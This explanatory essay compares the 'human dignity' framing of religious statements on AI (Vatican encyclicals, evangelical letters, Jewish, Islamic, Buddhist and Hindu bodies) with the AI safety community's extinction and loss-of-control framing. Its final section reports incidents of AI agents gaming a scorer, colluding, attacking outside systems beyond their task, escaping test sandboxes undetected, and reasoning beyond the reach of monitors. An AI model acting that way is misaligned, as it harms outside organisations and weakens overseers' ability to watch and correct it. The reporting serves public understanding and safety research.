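# Human dignity and human extinction as framings in religious statements on AI

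## The two framings and who uses them

Religious leaders and AI safety researchers have both warned the public about artificial intelligence (AI), but mostly about different dangers. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. In July 2024 representatives of eleven world religions met in Hiroshima to discuss AI and peace. In his message to the meeting, *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines* (2024), Pope Francis asked them to unite behind "a proactive commitment to protect human dignity in this new era of machines".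 Human dignity here means the worth that every person has by being human, which nobody can earn, lose or trade against other goods.

Francis does not use the word "extinction" in his message, and the word "dignity" does not appear in the press release. Both texts refer to the atomic bomb, but for different purposes. Francis saw "great symbolic importance" in the choice of Hiroshima, then spoke of war and machines that kill. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that because governments have cooperated to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons, they could do the same for AI.

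### What a framing is

A framing is a choice of what an issue is mainly about. In a 1993 account summarised in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, the communication scholar Robert Entman held that people frame an issue by picking out some aspects of it and making them more noticeable to an audience. In doing so they define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. They also draw attention away from what they leave out. People can frame an issue without saying anything false, and two people who agree on every fact about AI can still frame it differently.

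The 2023 statement is a good example because its organisers explained their selection. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they acknowledged that people were already discussing "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI". They included only extinction because, they said, it can be difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

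In the extinction framing, AI might kill all of humanity. The famous sentence gives no cause, but Hendrycks said in the press release that the threat could come from future systems more advanced than today's. He proposed global action, with guardrails and institutions in place before the danger arrives, and cited COVID-19 as a threat the public had not seen coming.

For Francis, the trouble begins much earlier, whenever a machine settles something that a person ought to decide. He argued that a machine chooses among options by fixed criteria or statistical inference, while people can also decide "in their hearts", with practical wisdom about what the decision will mean for others. People cause the problem by handing such decisions to machines. The victim is whoever the result affects, in the extreme case the person a weapon kills. Francis wanted people to keep "a space for proper human control"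 over the choices of AI programs, and he wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack.

Both sides ask for human control, but they mean different things by it. If doctors in a hospital approve whatever a program recommends, then by Francis's standard they have given away a decision that belongs to people, even if the program works as intended. Most AI safety researchers would not yet call this a loss of control, because the doctors can still overrule the program or switch it off.

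The disagreement over causes also appears in secular debate. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reviews work by Johnson and Verdicchio, who cautioned that people debating AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with that of the humans behind them, who drive the harm. This is a fair criticism of loose talk about machines "taking over", but it applies less to the 2023 press release, in which Hendrycks appealed to the AI industry and governments.

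*Method, Mind, and Morality* also describes a study that sorted AI news into four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, balanced risks, and effective accelerationism, roughly the view that AI development should go as fast as possible. Dignity is not among the four. Much of what religious leaders say about jobs or surveillance would fit under immediate societal risks, but Francis's objection to a machine that chooses to take a human life would apply whenever the machine arrived, whether it was a weapon on sale today or a superhuman system fifty years from now.

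### Terms from AI research

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people at most mental work, though definitions vary. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence, describes AGI as a single system able to do any task that human intelligence can do. *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, a May 2025 Time article by the journalist Billy Perrigo, uses a stricter definition, under which an AGI would do any task better than a human expert. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people.

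These definitions concern what a system can do, regardless of whether it thinks or understands anything. This matters for religious readers because *Antiqua et Nova*, issued by two Vatican offices, insists that AI cannot think in the human sense and that even an AGI that seemed truly intelligent would only be performing functions. A reader can accept both claims and still fear what the system might do.

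*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals and values that its makers or society intend. In *Hopes and Hazards of Artificial Intelligence*, the theologians Molhoek and Peters (2024) compared it to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. They also saw a gap in alignment, because an AI that faithfully serves a malicious owner is under human control but still dangerous. They noted that theologians have long known this problem as sin.

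*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Perrigo describes the worry that an AI smarter than humans might turn hostile to them, escape their control and cause a catastrophe. The fear is older than the 2023 statement. *Method, Mind, and Morality* also reviews a study by Fast and Horvitz, who examined 30 years of AI coverage in The New York Times and found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hopes for benefits in fields such as healthcare.

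### The two groups

The AI safety community consists of researchers, campaigners and company staff whose first concern is catastrophe from advanced AI. A broader group signed the 2023 statement, including the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as scholars of pandemics and climate change and a former president of Estonia. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed while running the companies building the most advanced systems, but the leaders of Meta did not sign.

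People who agreed that AI was dangerous did not always agree on what to do about it. In another open letter from 2023, which Molhoek and Peters discuss, the signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but no moratorium followed. The extinction statement contained no such demand, which helps to explain why the heads of those labs could sign it.

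The religious side is even more varied. Catholic News Service's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* (2024) listed Buddhists, Hindus, Zoroastrians and Bahá'ís at Hiroshima, along with Jews, Christians and Muslims. But most of the long documents come from the Vatican, and most of the others from Christians in the United States, so a claim about "religious leaders" in general rests largely on Christian evidence.

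Within that evidence, both evangelicals and Catholics appeal to dignity. A group of American evangelicals issued a statement on AI in 2019. Christianity Today (2019) reported that Russell Moore, who then led the Southern Baptists' public policy arm, said at the time that the church must insist on uses of AI consistent with the "dignity and worth" of people created in God's image. He added that no issues kept him awake at night like technology and AI.

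Religious leaders who share doctrine have made different political requests. In May 2025 evangelical and other Christian leaders wrote to President Donald Trump that America must win the AI race, though not at any cost. In June several committee chairmen of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) asked Congress, in the *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025), for a regulatory framework informed by ethical principles. Two weeks later Logos & Sofia (2025), a working group of faith leaders, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose a proposed federal moratorium on state regulation of AI.

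The two groups also overlap. Microsoft signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, the pledge at the centre of the Hiroshima meeting, and Microsoft executives signed the extinction statement. Perrigo saw the letter to Trump as a sign of growing ties between religious and AI safety groups because representatives of the Future of Life Institute had passed it to journalists. The institute campaigns against existential risk from AI, meaning extinction or a disaster from which humanity never recovers. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and an atheist, was a guest at the Vatican's launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI in May 2026.

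### What authority the religious documents carry

A sentence in an encyclical and a sentence in an open letter can look alike and carry very different weight.

An encyclical is a letter from a pope. Hedges (2026) explains in *Religious Authority and the Global Conversation on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* that such letters once circulated among local churches, and that popes have used them since the nineteenth century to clarify and update Catholic teaching. Popes do not normally use encyclicals to define infallible doctrine, but Catholics still owe the teaching in them serious assent. Catholics are more free to disagree with a pope's judgement on a particular policy than with the moral principle behind it. People outside the Church have no duty to obey, but Leo XIV wrote *Magnifica Humanitas* for a wider public, and Hedges points out that he argued from universal human rights as well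 as from the belief that God created people in his image. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical with which Leo XIII began modern Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on society, work, property and peace.

*Antiqua et Nova* is a doctrinal note, which ranks lower. Two Vatican departments wrote it, one for doctrine and one for culture and education. Francis approved it and ordered its publication, but it remains their text. They meant it especially for people who hand on the faith, such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, and hoped that others would read it too. The doctrine department often writes to correct errors, but the commentary *AI and the Vatican* observes that this was not the aim here. The ethicist Alexander Filipović describes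 the note as a summary of what popes and Vatican offices had already said about AI, which makes it a fair guide to the Vatican's settled view at the start of 2025.

Francis's message to Hiroshima was a greeting that an archbishop read aloud, and long stretches of it repeat the speech Francis gave to the G7 leaders a month before. He could only make requests of those present, since most of the religions represented do not recognise a pope. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, developed the Rome Call, a voluntary pledge that commits only the companies, governments and religious leaders that have signed it.

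An open letter binds even fewer people and commits them to less. The Christians who wrote to Trump had no power over him, and evangelicals have no central authority that could turn the letter into teaching. The letter's signatories range from the general superintendent of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, to a man who described himself as "Christian and father". The 2023 extinction statement has the same standing, because its weight comes from the reputation of the people who signed it.

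The main religious documents, in order of date, are these:

- February 2020: the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary pledge.
- 9–10 July 2024: the Hiroshima meeting, where leaders of many religions signed the Rome Call and heard Francis's message.
- 28 January 2025: *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note from two Vatican departments.
- 21 May 2025: the open letter from evangelical and other Christian leaders to President Trump.
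- 15 May 2026: *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, which the Vatican released on 25 May.

### Exceptions on both sides

The dignity and extinction framings differ in emphasis. On the safety side, Hendrycks said in the same 2023 press release that the harms people already suffer from AI need attention, and he named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment.

*Antiqua et Nova* discusses "existential risk" in its passage on warfare and says the danger "demands serious attention". Its next paragraph calls misuse by people with malicious intentions the "more immediate and pressing concern". The evangelical letter, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), goes further. Its signatories wanted powerful tools to cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Ted Peters signed that letter.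 He and Molhoek had already quoted the extinction statement in full and urged theologians to engage with the subject.

The most prominent exception came on 28 September 2026, when Leo XIV told reporters on his flight home from France that experts' concerns about AI should be taken seriously and were not "fake news". He called for work to ensure that AI "does not get to a point where it could destroy humanity", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026). Trump had called such fears a hoax at the United Nations the week before. Leo was not "in panic mode", Dulle (2026) wrote in *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe*, a report for the Catholic magazine America. His usual subject had not changed either. Three days earlier, at the UN cultural agency UNESCO, he had argued that AI can correlate data but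 cannot tell people what life means, and had warned that people now judge one another by efficiency, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pope Leo at UNESCO*. A remark to reporters also has far less standing than an encyclical, and a Catholic who wants to know what Leo teaches about AI would turn first to the one he signed four months before the flight.

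## What human dignity means in religious statements on AI

The second chapter of Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* follows the account of human dignity in *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration that the Vatican's doctrine office spent five years writing. An internal panel found the first draft unsatisfactory, and Francis later asked for changes to a nearly finished draft because he wanted more about poverty, migration, war and other present-day violations of dignity. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, the head of the office, wrote that the declaration's opening sections should help people avoid the "frequent confusion" around the word "dignity".

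### Four senses of one word

The Vatican declaration distinguishes four senses of the word "dignity". People often say that nobody can take away a person's dignity, but also that poverty or torture robs its victims of it. These claims would contradict each other if the word had only one sense.

*Ontological dignity* is the worth a person has simply by existing, and nothing the person does or suffers can remove it. Christians add that God willed, created and loves each person. *Moral dignity* depends on how people use their freedom, so a torturer can lose it, but he keeps his ontological dignity, which others must still respect. *Social dignity* concerns living conditions, which can be so bad that they contradict a person's worth. *Existential dignity* concerns how people experience their own lives. Someone who lacks nothing essential may still struggle to live with peace or hope, and illness,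 addiction or violence at home can make a life feel undignified.

Only ontological dignity is equal in everyone and impossible to lose or give up. A machine therefore cannot lower anyone's worth. When Catholics say that AI threatens dignity, they mean that people might use machines to treat others as if they were worth less, or to force them into conditions that contradict their worth.

The Vatican grounds this worth in the first chapter of Genesis, where God creates man and woman in his own image. In the doctrine office's 2024 declaration, "image" refers to "the dignity of man and woman" rather than to their intellectual abilities. If it meant intelligence, a machine that reasoned better than people would seem to resemble God more closely than they do. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* fits a little uneasily with the declaration, since it opens by calling intelligence an essential aspect of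 how God made people in his image. But both texts attach dignity to human nature, whether or not a particular person can use the abilities that go with it, so in both an unborn child and an unconscious patient have full dignity.

The Vatican bases dignity on membership of the human species. Some people prefer to speak of "personal" dignity and count only those who can reason as persons, but the Vatican objects that dignity would then depend on someone's judgement about who reasons well enough. Basing dignity on species protects the weakest people, but it also means that no AI system could ever have dignity, whatever the system turned out to be like. Animals have a value of their own under this account, but not dignity. The Vatican holds that people can recognise human dignity by reason alone, without the Bible, and cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 as a secular statement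 of it.

### From dignity to design

Nothing in this definition mentions machines, and it takes several further steps to get from it to rules for AI.

If people's worth does not depend on what they can do, then nobody may treat them only as a means to something else. The best-known version of this principle is the philosopher Immanuel Kant's, that we must treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" allows for ordinary dealings such as taking a bus, in which a passenger uses the driver as a means. The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of Catholic bishops in the 1960s, applied the idea to work by condemning conditions that turn people into "mere tools for profit".

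The next step is the claim that AI systems treat people as data or units of output when they sort applicants by risk, replace workers or optimise their hours. *Antiqua et Nova* repeats Francis's demand that we refuse to identify "the uniqueness of the person" with a set of data. This step is the easiest to dispute. A bank can score an applicant without believing that she is nothing more than her score, just as a teacher can mark an exam without believing that about a pupil. Sorting people cannot be wrong in itself, so the wrong must lie in something else, such as letting the score alone decide or refusing to listen to the person it describes.

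Leo then argues, in paragraphs 102 to 105 of the encyclical, that a system's design already contains a view of the person. The Vatican had made the same point in its 2025 note, which says that products reflect the worldview of the people who develop, own, use and regulate them. For example, someone has to decide what a program that ranks patients for surgery should maximise. If they choose years of future employment, the program will rank a retired woman below a young man. That judgement is made before any hospital uses the program, and a hospital that follows the instructions perfectly will repeat it every day.

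Governance has to cover the design of AI as well as its use, because a law that covered only how hospitals use a program would come too late for a patient harmed by the way it was designed. *Antiqua et Nova* asks developers, owners, operators and regulators, as well as users, to judge whether a system respects human dignity by examining its aims, its means and the overall view of the human being behind it. The Vatican accepts that AI in general can serve good or bad ends, but it denies that a finished system, with a goal somebody chose, is neutral until somebody misuses it.

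### Efficiency and its alternatives

Engineers without any ill will could build the surgery program by treating what they can measure as the whole question. Francis's explanation was the technocratic paradigm, his name for letting efficiency, control and profit decide what matters. He developed the idea in *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, and Leo returns to it in paragraphs 92 to 96 of his own encyclical. In the Vatican's account, the paradigm includes the belief that technology alone can solve all the world's problems.

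This is a criticism of a way of judging, and people who like technology and efficiency can agree with it. *Antiqua et Nova* welcomes AI in farming, education and medicine. It objects to a hospital choosing patients "based predominantly on economic measures or metrics of efficiency", and the word "predominantly" still allows a hospital with ten beds and twenty patients to consider cost.

Catholic social teaching also has principles for judging what people should aim for. The *common good* is the social conditions that let people, as groups or individuals, reach their fulfilment more fully and easily. *Solidarity* is a commitment to the good of others, above all the weak. *Subsidiarity* requires larger bodies to help smaller ones without taking over what they can do for themselves. The Church also teaches that God intended the earth's goods for everyone, so private owners have duties to people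 who own nothing.

These principles sometimes conflict when applied to AI. Subsidiarity counts against a few companies setting the terms for every school and hospital in the world, but it also counts against a national ministry doing so where a school could decide for itself. Solidarity may favour leaving the decision to the ministry if poor schools would otherwise get nothing. People must consider these principles but still have to use their own judgement for much of the decision.

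Leo's encyclical also uses two biblical images of building. At Babel, in Genesis, people who share one language build a city and a tower reaching to heaven because they want to make a name for themselves. God confuses their speech and scatters them. Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, returns to a ruined Jerusalem and organises its people to rebuild the wall, with many families repairing the stretch beside their own house. The two projects differ in their purpose and in who has a say in them. Both are ambitious, so the lesson cannot be that people should not build. Nehemiah's wall is also a fair illustration of subsidiarity.

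### Transhumanism

Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, and perhaps eventually become more than human. Leo rejects this in paragraphs 115 to 126, for reasons that follow from the definition of dignity. If worth does not rise and fall with ability, then a person who is old, ill or slow is not a defective version of someone better, and an enhanced person would not be worth more than anyone else. The Vatican's 2024 declaration also attributes dignity to body and soul together, so leaving the body behind would discard part of what has dignity.

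Catholics can accept hearing implants and gene therapy without contradicting any of this. The same declaration describes human nature as a gift that people did not create, and accepts that they can "nurture, develop, and enhance" their abilities. But it is hard to say where enhancing an ability ends and replacing human nature begins, and describing human nature as a gift does not settle the question.

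Transhumanists also have an answer to the charge that they rank people by ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose later book *Superintelligence* strongly influenced the AI safety community, argued in 2005 that human and posthuman dignity are compatible and that people could respect both. A transhumanist can want longer lives for everyone and think no less of those who decline. Against that view, Leo's position has to rest on the claim that human limits are themselves part of a good life, which is harder to defend to someone who does not believe in a creator.

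### A refusal without appeal

A woman asks a bank for a loan. A program compares her past behaviour with that of other customers and rejects her application. The clerk cannot explain the result, cannot change it and knows of nobody who can. In the same way, a program at her insurer denies coverage for a treatment.

She still has all her ontological dignity. Her social dignity may suffer if she cannot pay for a home or get well. Her existential dignity may suffer too, because having nobody to argue with can make people feel helpless. The managers who bought the programs so that nobody would have to listen to people like her have damaged their own moral dignity.

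*Antiqua et Nova* gives several reasons against the loan refusal. The data may reflect society's prejudices, and companies often collect it without people noticing. A person's past should not be used to deny her the chance to change, and a program that predicts her future from her past leaves no room for mercy or forgiveness. Someone must also be accountable for the decision, because only human beings can be morally responsible. The document urges caution in delegating social and economic judgements to algorithms, but says decisions about a patient's treatment should "never be delegated to AI".

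Suppose the bank fixes the data and its program becomes fairer and more accurate than any loan officer. That would answer the complaint about prejudice but not the one about mercy and responsibility, which is what dignity adds to an ordinary concern with bias. The woman could still reasonably ask for a person who will hear facts the program did not have, give her a reason, and have the authority to reverse the decision if it was wrong.

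But human officers have prejudices of their own, and an applicant they have turned away for years might prefer the program. If appeals let bias back in, some people will be heard but get worse decisions. The best arrangement is probably a program that makes the routine decisions and a trained person with real authority who hears appeals and must give written reasons. That would meet the Vatican's concerns about loans, but not its rule that a human being must make the initial decision about medical treatment.

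### Whether other religions mean the same thing

Jewish thought comes closest to the Vatican's meaning, partly because Jews and Christians share Genesis. The Rabbinical Assembly, the association of Conservative rabbis, pairs "human dignity" with *tzelem Elohim*, Hebrew for the image of God, in its *Resolution on Truth and Compassion in the Exercise of Public Power*. Its *Resolution on Human Dignity, Fairness, and Pluralism* uses a different term, *k'vod habriyot*, the honour due to created beings, which has priority in Jewish law. In the Talmudic passage that the rabbis cite, this honour can override a prohibition, though the sages largely limited this to rules made by rabbis. Dignity in this sense is one legal consideration that can outweigh others in a particular case, whereas in Catholic teaching it is the foundation of the others.

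Neither resolution is about AI. Judaism has no single teaching authority, as the website Faith & Technology explains, so no Jewish body could issue an encyclical on AI. The site points instead to a responsum (a written answer to a question of Jewish law) on AI and autonomous machines by Rabbi Daniel Nevins, which the Conservative movement's law committee approved in June 2019. Some Jewish leaders have applied the language of dignity directly to AI. In October 2025, they joined Christians in Rome to sign a statement on the technology. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* reports that the statement called for ethical boundaries that preserve human dignity and keep AI under human control.

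The International Islamic Fiqh Academy is a council of Muslim jurists that belongs to the Organization of Islamic Cooperation (*fiqh* means Islamic jurisprudence). In *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it ruled that developing and using AI is permissible by default, subject to six conditions. The AI's purpose, funding and results must be lawful. It must also bring benefit and prevent harm, not insult religions, protect information and people's rights and freedoms, not threaten security, and be honest and transparent.

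The word "dignity" does not appear in the resolution. Islam has the idea, since the Quran says that God has honoured the children of Adam, but here the jurists reasoned in terms of permission, benefit and harm. Weighing benefit against harm allows trade-offs that ontological dignity forbids, although the resolution's separate condition on rights limits them. The jurists also asked for a study of whether AI could have legal personality. Legal personality need not imply that a machine has any inner worth, but the Vatican would be unlikely to leave the question open.

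Buddhists use the word "dignity" in some places and hardly at all in others. Soka Gakkai International (SGI), a Buddhist movement that began in Japan, uses it constantly. Its undated *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* on military AI asks governments to judge the technology by respect for human dignity. In July 2026 it issued *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, whose full title includes "the Dignity of Life", a wider phrase that need not be limited to human beings. The Toda Peace Institute's *SGI Issues Statement on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) notes that SGI cited Leo's encyclical, so at least one Buddhist body found the Catholic argument close enough to its own to use.

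When Buddhists speak mainly to one another, they put other ideas before human dignity. The International Buddhist Confederation's *Declaration of the 2nd Global Buddhist Summit 2026* (2026), which does not discuss AI, mentions human dignity once, in a passage on business. The declaration is founded on dependent origination, the teaching that everything arises in dependence on other things. The Buddhism & AI Initiative, which talked to more than fifty Buddhist leaders, AI professionals and social innovators before it began, says it is based on interdependence, compassion and relational ethics, and wants AI to benefit "all beings". According to *Bridging Buddhist Wisdom and AI Ethics*, published by the translation project 84000, the project chose compassion, interdependence and non-harming for a workshop with AI researchers in July 2025.

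Compassion was again a recurring word, along with responsibility, at a conference on AI in the Dalai Lama's library in Dharamsala that October, according to the Office of the Dalai Lama's *Mind & Life Dialogue XXXIX* (2025). Geshé Lodoe Sangpo, a monk who spoke there, said that AI cannot love but can help people love better. The Dalai Lama's own published remarks were about dialogue and the study of the mind.

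Buddhists may use "dignity" partly to get diplomats to listen. But Soka Gakkai has long taught the dignity of life to its own members, so Buddhist statements could equally differ in their use of the word because they come from different schools.

Some Buddhists disagree with the Vatican about who has worth. In *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?*, Travagnin (2026) asks whether AI is a skilful method of teaching or could be a "virtuous friend" on the way to enlightenment. She cites the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, who holds that Buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment, pervades all things, including AI. Mori does not speak for Buddhists in general, but if he is right, the sacred extends beyond the line the Vatican draws around the human species.

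Hindu writers on AI mostly begin with *dharma*, which means duty or the right order of things. In *A Hindu Perspective on AI Risks and Opportunities*, an essay on the Future of Life Institute's website, Chinmay Pandya argues from dharma, harmony, balance and interconnectedness. Pandya is a leader of the All World Gayatri Pariwar, a movement that says it has 100 million members, and the G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Policy Paper* (2026) includes him under India in its list of religious work on AI by country. A speech published by the Indian Institute of Public Administration derives fairness, transparency and accountability from dharma and *ahimsa*, or non-harm, and puts the welfare of all beings above narrow commercial interests.

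These writers would probably agree with the Vatican about the woman at the bank, because the speaker at the Indian institute wanted AI decisions that people can understand and the Muslim jurists required transparency. They would agree less about human nature. In *Why Hindus Should be AI Optimists*, an opinion piece for the magazine Hinduism Today, Katir (2026) accepts that misuse of AI could annihilate mankind but still urges Hindus to be hopeful, because he sees AI as part of a divinely guided evolution towards spiritual growth. He treats human nature as a stage in that evolution, whereas Leo wants to protect it from transhumanism.

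"Dignity" therefore translates well between Jews and Christians, and well enough for Soka Gakkai. For the Muslim jurists, most of the other Buddhists and the Hindus, it is at most close to the ideas they rely on. The groups behind an interfaith statement on human dignity can all be sincere while holding different beliefs about why people matter and whether anything else does too.

### The charge of vagueness

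The bioethicist Ruth Macklin made the best-known case against the concept of dignity in a 2003 British Medical Journal editorial, "Dignity is a useless concept". She argued that in medical ethics it means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. Critics say that any further meaning people give the word comes from their own convictions. Both opponents and supporters of assisted dying, for example, appeal to dignity.

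The Vatican concedes that "human dignity" is open to many interpretations, and complains that people misuse it to justify an "arbitrary proliferation of new rights". It responds by tying dignity to an objective human nature. This makes the concept more precise for people who accept the Catholic account of that nature, but not for the people the Vatican needs to persuade.

A bishop who wants more AI regulation and a government that wants less can both use terms such as "human flourishing." The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity Discussion Draft* (2026), which addresses recommendations to the G20 governments, quotes President Trump's executive order on American leadership in AI. The order lists "human flourishing" as an aim beside economic competitiveness and national security. Trump issued it to remove barriers to AI development.

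The better reply is that dignity can guide policy by ruling things out, even among people who disagree about its source. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The judges held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects. The ruling is not vague, and many people find it too rigid.

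Lawmakers can also turn the principle into procedure. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Where the law permits such decisions, the person can usually ask for a human to step in, give her side and contest the result. The woman at the bank could use that rule without knowing any theology. The Rome Call's principles, which include transparency and accountability, are a looser attempt to do the same.

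Macklin could answer that respect for autonomy would have produced Article 22 just as well, and she may be right about a competent adult who wants a loan. But autonomy offers little to an unconscious patient whom a program has ranked last, because he can't make choices for anyone to respect. The Vatican's definition of dignity covers him fully, but it establishes only that he counts as much as everyone else, not which of two such patients should get the last hospital bed.

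## What extinction and loss of control mean, and how they differ from a loss of dignity

A hospital program that ranks an unconscious patient last may be working as its designers intended. People who warn of extinction mostly worry about AI systems that do things nobody intended and that people can no longer stop.

Extinction and loss of control are separate dangers. A few people could use an obedient AI to kill everyone, including themselves, without any loss of control. Machines could also escape human control and leave everybody alive. The AI safety community fears both, but its best-known argument is that loss of control could lead to extinction.

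### The loss-of-control argument

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that within a couple of years people may share the world with AI agents smarter than anyone alive. These agents might have drives that differ from those of their overseers, and "capabilities we can’t effectively constrain". Humanity, he concluded, may not survive. His reasoning has four premises:

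1. AI systems become more capable than people.
2. Their goals are not reliably the ones people intended.
3. They gain the means to act on those goals.
4. People cannot correct or stop them.

A sceptic can accept that AI systems beat most people at programming and still reject premise 1. Programming suits AI systems because a computer can check their answers and they can practise millions of times. They can't practise governing a country that way, so they might stay superhuman at some things and poor at others for decades.

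AI research consists largely of programming, so a system that programs well could help to remove its successors' weaknesses, which is a difficulty for the sceptic. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low in August 2026, but less confidently than before, because its models had become too capable for its best tests. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but adds that they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

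Premise 2 rests on how developers make these systems. They reward results in training rather than writing the behaviour line by line, and a system can learn to get the reward in ways they never wanted. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a test of hacking skill that accidentally included some impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. They seemed mainly to be looking for information about the automatic scorer, to trick it into passing them.

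Perhaps a bad test caused this behavior, rather than a bad goal. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that setting impossible tasks is a well-known way to make agents cheat. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a similar explanation for four break-ins by Anthropic's own models. According to Anthropic, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is a low rate, but an earlier search had missed one of the four break-ins, and Claude itself did much of the reading.

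The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network, so faulty set-up does not explain everything that followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. According to a critic summarised in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had written to Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from the letter.

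Premise 2 does not require malice. Passing a test by any available means is a goal that nobody at OpenAI intended. No one has found a model with a stable, hidden aim that it pursues everywhere. In a summary of the Hugging Face investigation, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates a severe hidden aim of that kind as very unlikely, but lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The evidence from 2026 is much stronger for unreliable goals than for hostile ones.

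The sceptic's strongest argument is that even a system with bad goals needs the means to act on them. A program that has broken into a company's computers is still far from being able to overpower humanity. It runs on machines that people own, in buildings they can enter, and uses electricity they supply. The attack on Hugging Face died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July.

The incident weakened the assumption that separate AI systems would act separately. Together the agents achieved things that none could have managed alone, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Systems also may not need to seize anything, because companies already give agents access to code and networks to save money. Benton thinks competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety.

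As for premise 4, people did correct things in 2026. After the incident in its own tests, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. By 1 October it had resumed most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training. Aviation became safe in much the same way, by learning from crashes. But learning from failures only works if people survive them and can see what went wrong.

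AISI doubts that they will keep seeing it. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another, checking its actions and its written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that make this possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

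*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news account, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was on problems that would take the student about six minutes. A monitor that works by reading a system's reasoning has nothing to check in such cases.

AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, 45% of its attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor with access only to its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. About one run in six therefore ended in an undetected escape. The researchers were testing a version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the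 escapes that needed the most complicated steps. People can still stop these systems, although they are losing some of their ability to watch them.

In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is noted, and in October METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report that covers this risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned Anthropic's methods but affirmed that the risk is low. This finding offers some reassurance about the models of mid-2026, but it does not refute the loss-of-control argument, which is about more capable systems.

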